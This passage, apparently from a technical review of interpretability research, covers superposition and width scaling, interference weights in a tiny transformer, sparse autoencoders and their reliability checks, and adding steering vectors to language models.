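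If the network stores some features perfectly and ignores the rest, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, so how fast the loss falls with width depends on the data. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5 and the network stores the d most common features, the loss falls as 1/d^0.5.

If the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference instead. It depends mainly on the squared overlaps between directions. For many well-spread vectors in a network of width d, these average about 1/d, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. In the largest toy models, Liu and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions. The rule fails when frequencies fall off steeply, because the loss then depends mostly on rare features crowded into a small region.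 Guo and colleagues later added that the loss falls as 1/d only once the network is wide enough to store every feature, and that width has a much weaker effect below that point.

Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to 72 billion parameters. They rescaled the rows of each output matrix to length 1 and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

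L = C / d^α + L₀

where L₀ is a separate constant for each family and collection. With 16 such constants, C and α, the fit has 18 parameters. It gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

The measured overlap is weak evidence for superposition, because almost any output matrix would have it. For 50,000 rows of 768 numbers, the mean squared overlap cannot be lower than 98.5% of 1/768 (the Welch bound). Random rows give 1/768, so an untrained model would pass the same test. Liu and colleagues compared their toy models with random vectors and found that training usually made the overlaps more even, but they did not make this comparison for the language models. The measurement does rule out rows bunched around a few directions, whose mean squared overlap would be much larger.

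Lee and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers reported that directions for unrelated concepts in a language model are at right angles under a suitable measure. Others then pointed out that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too.

Another difficulty is that Liu and colleagues count each token as a feature. Tokens can share features, such as "plural" or "French", and then their vectors overlap even if the features don't. For example, if a model of width 16 has 16 features at right angles, each with value +1 or −1, they can combine into 65,536 different token vectors. That is more than enough for GPT-2's vocabulary, and the mean squared overlap of these vectors is almost exactly 1/16. The features don't interfere with each other, but the matrix of token vectors would be classed as in strong superposition if each token counted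 as a feature.

The exponent is informative only if it comes from the width. Wider models in these families are generally also deeper, and the number of parameters grows roughly as d^2.5. Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss must come from limited processing in the layers, but argue that this part should shrink at a similar rate because designers roughly balance width and depth. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/d scaling without superposition. In that theory, many parameters do the same job with independent errors, which average out as the model grows.

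A more telling experiment would change the overlap in language models of the same width and check whether the loss also changes. The closest evidence Liu and colleagues offer is nGPT, a transformer design that keeps activations and the rows of weight matrices at length 1. It trains faster than the standard design, which they interpret as a benefit of stronger superposition, but it changes too much at once to isolate the cause. Shi and colleagues add that Liu and colleagues' analysis covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers.

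### Connections that nobody would want

If directions in the residual stream overlap, some components should be connected in ways that don't help the model. When one component writes along the vector a and a later one reads along b, the strength of their connection is the inner product b·a, whether or not the connection is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unhelpful connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

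The simplest example from Olah and colleagues is a network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. It has 10,000 connections from input features to output features, but only the 100 that link each feature to itself serve the task. The rest are interference weights. When they trained the network twice from different random starts, the useful connections were similar in both runs, but the interference weights were unrelated. Discarding the weakest connections isn't enough to remove the interference, because in a network with a more complicated task, many interference weights were as large as useful ones.

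Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a transformer trained on text and code. The model has one attention layer and one MLP layer, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so the direct path from an input token to an output score is a fixed product of matrices. To deal with polysemantic neurons, they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer's output using a larger set of rarely active units. The transcoder has 4,096 units, which they treat as features, and a separate correction makes up for its errors.

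Multiplying out the matrices gives an explicit number for every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that run through attention. The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million connections. Training can't set each connection separately, because they are all computed from this smaller set of parameters. For instance, the 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to an output token all follow from the 2.1 million parameters in the model's two token tables.

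The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to each candidate's score, and the highest-scoring token on each is wrong: "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" has the highest overall score because it scores fairly well on all three.

The largest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse. If the connection were a separate parameter, training could have reduced it without making any prediction worse. In the actual model, reducing it means changing the vector for "IN" or the one for "utions", and each vector is used in thousands of other connections.

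A two-dimensional example shows how the largest connection can be useless. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and the output vectors for "T" and "E", both common after "IN", lie 60 degrees apart. To make both likely, the model points the vector for "IN" halfway between them, which gives an inner product of 0.87 with each. If the output vector for "utions" happens to point in that same direction, its inner product with "IN" is 1, the highest of the three. With more dimensions, the model could point the vector for "utions" away from "IN".

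The link is therefore good evidence of crowding, though longer training might have weakened it. Turner and colleagues trained the model in a single pass over about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, interference weights persisted after full training, though they became more regular.

The link from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to make the link irrelevant. Turner and colleagues therefore measure connections by effectiveness and helpfulness instead of size. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a connection changes the output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. The link to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from "IN". Among 7,765 connections sampled at random, the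 total harm from the harmful ones was about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing connections by size instead of effectiveness raised the loss much more.

Clearing away interference left 30% of the connections, about 99 million, which is more than 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues had hoped for a set small enough that a person could read it like a program. There is little room to cut further, since nearly half of the sampled connections help at least slightly on average, and a version reduced to 1% performed badly.

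They suspect that the connections are being described in the wrong units. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word are followed by tokens that begin one. This rule is a single connection between two classes of token, but if each class has 1,000 tokens, it becomes a million connections between individual tokens, each slightly helpful. The attention heads and some of the transcoder's features probably also mix several functions. The large number of surviving connections therefore doesn't measure interference, since many of them may reflect real structure described in an inconvenient way.

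### From weights to activations

Weights show which features could interfere, but not how often those features are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that there was no further evidence for this.

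One can settle whether the starting vectors of the residual stream show superposition. A model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 has to represent 50,000 features of the form "the current token is X" in 768 dimensions. If a read-out with a cut-off can identify each token, these vectors satisfy the superposition claim. But exactly one of these features is active at a time, so no others interfere with it. Later in the model, the vector at one position may have to represent the token's meaning, its role in the sentence and the topic of the text at once. The token table and the output matrix don't show how many features share the stream there.

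Similarly, how selectively a neuron responds doesn't establish whether features overlap in the residual stream. A neuron that responds only to French writes to the stream along a vector that may overlap with those of thousands of other neurons. Conversely, the three neurons that detect "social security" are polysemantic, but their combined output could add a direction to the stream that nothing else uses.

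The experiment by Turner and colleagues bears most directly on the residual stream, since every connection they measured into or out of their features passes through its 256 dimensions. It shows that a trained language model can have strong connections that only make its predictions worse. Repeating the experiment on a large model is currently impractical. Removing connections one at a time already took a lot of computation with 4,096 features, and Olah and colleagues report that dictionaries for large models have tens of millions, so there would be at least a hundred trillion pairs to test.

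## Splitting activations into sums of learned directions

To count the features in a residual stream, researchers first have to find their directions. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It splits activations the way sparse coding split the vector of "tie", and it can learn from billions of vectors. Researchers usually call these directions features, but they disagree about whether the directions match the features the model uses, so "entries" is a more neutral word.

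### From an activation vector to a short list

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder, which adds the entries up. For entry i, the encoder takes the inner product of the activation vector h with a learned vector wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

A negative bias acts as a threshold that the inner product must exceed before the entry counts as active. The decoder then computes

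ĥ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and c is a constant vector.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the stream has width 4 and the dictionary has eight entries. Entries e₁ to e₄ lie along the axes, and the other four are g₁ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), g₂ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), g₃ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and g₄ = (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Let e₁ stand for "plural" and g₁ for "household object", and let the vector at "keys" be 3e₁ + 2g₁ = (4, 1, 1, 1). The encoder's weights for each entry are that entry's own direction, each bias is −1.5, and c is zero.

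| Entry | Inner product with (4, 1, 1, 1) | Value after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ ("plural") | 4 | 2.5 |
| e₂, e₃, e₄ | 1 each | 0 |
| g₁ ("household object") | 3.5 | 2 |
| g₂, g₃, g₄ | 1.5 each | 0 |

Two of the eight entries remain active. The decoder adds them up to (3.5, 1, 1, 1), which is close to the original vector, although the value for "plural" is too low.

A real SAE starts with random directions. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the average of

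‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each value by the length of its direction stops the SAE from evading the penalty with small values and long directions.

With λ = 0.2, the list in the table has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.90, for a total loss of 1.15. The list 4e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ has no error, but its values add up to 7, so its loss is 1.40. The correct list, 3e₁ + 2g₁, also has no error, and its loss is 1.00. The penalty therefore favours the short description over a longer one that is equally exact. It also makes values too small, because lowering "plural" from 3 to 2.9 adds 0.01 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.02. Newer designs reduce this effect. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE learns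 a threshold for each entry.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. They decomposed the activations of the MLP layer's 512 neurons, not the residual stream. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. Many of its entries each responded to a single recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or Arabic script.

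*Towards Monosemanticity* describes earlier attempts to train models without superposition, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower next-token prediction loss even though no directions overlap, so the researchers turned to decomposing models after training.

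Classical sparse coding has more powerful methods than an SAE's encoder for finding which dictionary entries are active. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they scale badly and might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE computes each entry's activation with one inner product and a ReLU, much as a neuron in the next layer would. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory measure of whether a dictionary was correct, and they took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

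The following year Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved to the residual stream of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning the variation of the activations around their mean. Many entries were dead, which here means inactive on a sample of ten million tokens:

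| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live entries, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Some entries counted as dead may simply respond to something very rare, but Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number.

One entry in the largest dictionary responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained on text alone. Many other entries each respond to one concept in several languages, and steering with entries changed the model's output in ways that matched their interpretations. Such entries support the additivity claim better than the variance figure does, because additivity requires a feature to keep the same direction across very different inputs. However, they are selected examples, and the group says its list of features is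 incomplete.

### Random dictionaries

An SAE is trained to approximate activations as sparse sums of directions, whether or not the model builds them that way. Explaining 65% of the variance is therefore weak evidence for additivity unless an SAE would explain much less on activations without that structure, or with meaningless directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. They trained SAEs with 73,728 dictionary entries on the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline they fixed the dictionary at its random starting directions and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder and trained the dictionary. In a third, called soft-frozen, each dictionary direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting direction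 was at least 0.8.

With about 160 dictionary entries active per token, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. The version with a fixed random dictionary explained 58%, the one with a fixed encoder 60%, and the soft-frozen one 79%. For another SAE design, a language model used written descriptions of entries to predict their activity, with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the fully trained one.

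A soft-frozen dictionary can still contain a good deal of learned structure, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature direction in the model. Two random directions at this width typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen dictionary is the cleaner comparison, and it leaves a gap of 27 percentage points that can be attributed to learning the directions. But it also shows that much of the explained variance comes from having tens of thousands of directions to choose from.

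### Untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, keeping the trained token tables in some versions. They then trained SAEs on the residual streams of all versions, had a language model describe what activates each entry, and tested whether that model could use the description to recognise the tokens that activate the entry.

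In the larger models, trained and random transformers had similar scores and similar results on several measures of reconstruction. The smaller models showed a clearer gap, as Bricken and colleagues had found for their one-layer transformer. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

An untrained transformer still adds layer updates to a token vector, so its activations contain much information about the current token. Random matrices don't destroy this structure, because multiplying a sparse sum Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ by a matrix W gives Σᵢ zᵢ(Waᵢ), which has the same feature values and different directions. An SAE can find an entry for a particular word in such a network, and the description of that entry will be accurate. The decomposition is then correct, but it reflects structure that the transformer did not learn.

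Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activate each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they still responded to only one or a few. The group claims only that the usual scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

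One of their smaller experiments poses a bigger problem for the additivity claim. They ran a random two-layer network on Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, and separately on sparse sums of known features. SAEs reconstructed both sets of outputs about equally sparsely. So a sparse SAE reconstruction of a layer's output doesn't show that the network received or computed a sparse set of features.

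### Known features that the dictionary misses

Even if activations are sparse sums, an SAE may decompose them incorrectly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Their SAEs matched the data in both the number of entries and the number active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

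The experiment has 20 features active in 100 dimensions, so the interference in each read-out is about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, against a signal of roughly 1. Even with the correct dictionary, hundreds of absent features would exceed a threshold of 0.5. In the million-feature example, with 50 features active in 4,096 dimensions, the interference was only 0.11. The recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, but the experiment does show that a good reconstruction can come from the wrong directions.

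Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an SAE can fail to recover features even without superposition. They trained an SAE with four entries on four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but not when one feature occurred only together with another.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the token "short" has the features "starts with S" and "short", whose directions are at right angles, and both have value 1. Using one entry for each feature would give a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points halfway between them describes the same vector exactly, with a penalty of only 1.41. The SAE therefore learns an entry for "short" that includes the direction of "starts with S", and switches off the main "starts with S" entry on that word. Chanin and colleagues call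 this feature absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One entry was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where an entry for the word itself was active instead. Setting the "short" entry to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. Setting it to zero had little effect after they removed the part of the entry that lay along a linear probe's "starts with S" direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

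A related effect is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general entry with several specific ones. "Mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry", and in one SAE the letter L had separate entries for upper and lower case. Splitting need not lose information, but it means the number of entries depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

In both cases the activations can be perfectly additive, as they are by construction in the four-feature experiment. Absorption is therefore evidence against reading the entries as the model's own features, but not against additivity. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can separate two features that always occur together.

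### Different runs, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of such SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their entries for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 entries.

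Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a ReLU and the standard sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these entries had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they were not all noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

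Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries each on the residual stream of GPT-2 to see which entries fail to reappear. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most entries reappeared either in nearly all of them or in nearly none. The unstable entries, which rarely reappeared, were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation. Removing a given number of stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

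The individual unstable directions varied between runs, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. This could happen if activations spread evenly over a plane. An SAE can describe such activations with directions at 0 and 90 degrees or at 30 and 120 degrees, and which pair it learns depends on its random initialization. Neither pair is more correct, because the information is in the plane as a whole. A feature that takes the form of a circle would produce this ambiguity.

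The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the entries strictly matched the reference after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at both sizes. Some disagreement between dictionaries may therefore come from stopping training too early, which is hard to detect from reconstruction quality.

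### The part that dictionaries leave out

If activations were entirely sums of sparse features, the reconstruction error of a large SAE should consist mostly of features it hasn't learned. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation, and it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This linear part could contain missing features, since each would contribute to the error along a fixed direction.

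The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew with the number of active entries held fixed, while the linear part shrank. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAE for the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its entries were somewhat harder to interpret. A slower and more accurate way of choosing the active entries reduced the total error a little but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

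Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. Engels and colleagues suspect that much of this error isn't made up of undiscovered sparse features. If so, larger dictionaries won't remove it, and only part of the activation is a sum of sparse features. But the nonlinear error need not reflect nonlinear structure in the model, because the SAE is itself nonlinear.

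Another of their tests supports additivity. If features have nearly perpendicular directions and are either absent or present at a fixed strength, the squared length of the activation is close to the sum of the squared strengths of the active features. A linear probe that can read each feature can therefore also predict the squared length. This prediction was almost perfect for whole activations and notably worse for the nonlinear error. Passing the test does not prove additivity, because activations whose length varied mainly along one direction could also do well on it.

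### A theory of atomic features

Much of this evidence suggests that a dictionary's contents depend on how researchers train it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that one true dictionary could still underlie the variation. They had previously worked out how many features linear read-outs allow.

They start by assuming a strict form of additivity, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of M features. They also assume that the feature directions are spread out enough for the feature values to be recoverable, and that every combination of K features occurs, with values that vary freely. They then prove that this dictionary of M features, which they call atomic features, is essentially unique. Any dictionary that meets the same condition on its directions needs at least K entries for some activations, and at least 2K if it has fewer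 than M entries in total. If it has M entries and never uses more than K at a time, it is the original dictionary in a different order.

They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes two words, the new one and another that means "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient in a varied enough world.

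The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is so strong that it could count as evidence against that assumption. They therefore also prove a result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries too small to hold all the features. If an SAE fits nearly as well as possible and is allowed the right number of active entries, it recovers the most common features in its training data. A larger SAE recovers these and some rarer ones. The principle predicts that many entries of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different data will share the features common in both datasets, and that large enough dictionaries will contain both general features and their special cases.

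The theorem guarantees recovery of any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features too rare to fit in the dictionary. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary's size. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 entries. Simulated SAEs recovered far more features than that. The theory therefore predicts the direction of an effect but not the size of the overlap.

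Peng and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces vectors with 4,096. The SAEs' dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions. In the dictionaries with 4,096 directions, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries.

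For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two of the SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%. This rules out the explanation that any method would find the same directions because the texts were alike. It doesn't show that the models learned those directions during training, since simple token features might also recur in SAEs for an untrained model.

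The third test used hierarchies such as cities within countries and words grouped by their first letters. On average, recovery at every level was best in the two largest dictionary sizes. The entry for words that begin with "a" shows how splitting can reverse. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated it in SAEs for the Gemini model:

| Entries in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
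|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary has separate entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contains some of the general "a" direction, as in absorption. In the largest dictionary, the general entry reappears and the specific entries no longer contain that direction. But the largest dictionary could also use 128 active entries per text, while the other two could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active entries. That would explain why Chanin and colleagues found absorption so widely, without implying that it is a property of the models.

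Hierarchies, which are common in language, also limit what the theory can recover. Suppose "dog" is never active without "pet", and both have value 1. The sum a_pet + a_dog can also be written as 1.5 a_pet + (a_dog − 0.5 a_pet). Both versions use two entries, and each entry is active on the same texts in either version. So the data can determine when "dog" is active without determining its direction.

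The theory fits some of the results on random starts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable entries are active more often than unstable ones, as the recovery principle suggests, and very large dictionaries might overlap little because they have many rare entries. Nonlinear error fits less well, because the theory assumes an exact sum. The tests also don't show whether a chat model's residual stream behaves the same way. An embedding model only has to produce a vector that can be compared with others, whereas the vectors in a residual stream are used by later layers for further computation. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next step.

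### Additivity and superposition in the dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries have millions of live entries, while a residual stream has at most tens of thousands of dimensions. The number of entries isn't a reliable count of features, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary and splitting can fill the extra space. Recurring entries are a better basis for a count. In the size test on embedding models, there are about 2,970 recurring directions for a width of 3,072 and 2,840 for a width of 4,096, so they could in principle all be at right angles. In the comparison across training data, the overlaps amount to between about 4,300 and 9,700 directions, more than either model has dimensions. The largest dictionaries for the two models also share about 11,000 entries with similar patterns of activity.

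This is the strongest support that dictionary learning gives the superposition claim, but it depends on the assumption that features are sparse. If they aren't, a sparsity penalty can make common combinations of features look like single features. In the earlier model of width 16, 16 perpendicular features, each +1 or −1, combine into 65,536 token vectors. Describing a token by its features takes 16 active values of size 1, with a total penalty of 16λ. A single entry for the whole token takes one value of 4, with a penalty of 4λ. Given enough entries, an SAE would minimize the penalty by learning one per token, and those entries would recur across training runs even though the model has no more features than dimensions.

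The additivity claim has a similar difficulty, because an SAE with sixteen entries would perfectly reconstruct the network that has one neuron for each coloured shape, even though that network is not additive in colour and shape. Entries that stay the same across languages, or between text and images, are much better evidence of additivity than entries for single words. On that evidence, additivity is a good approximation for many common features, but the nonlinear error and the unstable subspaces are evidence against extending it to everything in the stream.

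SAE training also does not take into account how the model uses its activations, so a direction can improve the reconstruction even if no later layer uses it. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because an entry's effects on the model's output are not used to choose its direction and can therefore serve as an independent check.

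## Adding and perturbing directions in working models

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations along it while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. A probe alone can't show this, because it can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose "plural" lies along a direction a in the residual stream, and every later matrix maps a to zero. A probe would distinguish singular from plural perfectly, but adding or removing a would not change any prediction.

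A probe can also pick up the wrong property. If the subject of every training sentence is the noun nearest the verb, a probe meant to detect plural subjects may instead detect whether the nearest noun is plural. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream tests whether the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on that direction.

Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found linear classifiers that fully separated two groups of activations even for behaviours that steering hardly changed. That separation is weak evidence because Braun fitted and evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

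If perturbing activations along a direction changes the output, later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model writes along it when it processes ordinary text, because a large enough perturbation in almost any direction will change the output.

### Directions from contrasting prompts

The usual recipe for a steering vector, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Braun applied it to 36 behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. For a preference for immediate rewards, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One version of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun recorded the residual stream at that letter after block 13, subtracted the patient version from the impatient one, and averaged over 250 questions:

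s = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Steering the model means adding λs to the residual stream at the same block each time the model produces a token, where λ sets the strength.

If activations are sums of feature directions, each difference is also a sum, with one term for every feature that differs between the two versions. Averaging removes the terms that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. For example, if the impatient answer is A in half of the questions and B in the rest, the difference between the letters cancels. The terms for features that change consistently remain. If the impatient answers were also always shorter, s would contain a direction for short answers too.

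### Adding two directions together

If features add, adding two steering vectors should produce both effects, provided that later layers can read the two features separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this at block 2 of Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They built a gender direction from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and a wealth direction in the same way. The model continued the sentence "The other day I met someone who". When steered towards poverty, it wrote about a man with no money for food, and when steered towards female, it wrote about a woman with earrings. With both vectors, it wrote about a homeless woman with no money. These are single samples, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that interpretable steering doesn't establish that a direction is a feature of the model.

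In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested combinations on a larger scale, in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They made language vectors from translated sentences and a conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". They added each vector at the block where it worked best alone, which in Llama 3.1 8B was block 6 for language and block 14 for conciseness. When asked in English how vaccinations work, that model replied with two short lines of German. Kang and colleagues present this as a success, although the German contains mistakes such as "Kein Infektion" for "Keine Infektion".

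Both effects can appear together, but not reliably. On average, combining the language and conciseness vectors scored lower than prompting for a brief answer in the target language, and results varied widely between languages. A second pair, whose vectors were closer to perpendicular, worked better. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well, but this is a conjecture because they compared only two pairs and scored each with a different measure.

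When two feature vectors overlap, adding both could change how strongly a layer reads each one. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If both vectors in a pair have length 1 and are added together, a layer that reads each feature along its own direction gets 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second, instead of 1. This kind of failure is consistent with additivity, because adding overlapping directions produces it.

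Removing the overlap isn't enough, however. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences in two models and compared several ways of combining them. With two vectors, the average expression of the two traits, scored from 0 to 100 by a language model, fell by 16 to 40 points compared with steering for one trait at a time, and one trait often dominated. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the second vector's component along the first reduced the loss from 19 points to 16, a difference within the margin of error. With four vectors, most methods expressed the traits weakly or not at all.

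Part of the trouble may come from normalisation. Adding two steering vectors, each as long as the stream vector and at right angles to it and to each other, reduces the stream's original contents to 58% of their normalised strength. Subbiah and colleagues found that text often became incoherent when they added two vectors near full strength. When they averaged vectors of equal length and limited the total, the text was more coherent but the traits were usually weaker.

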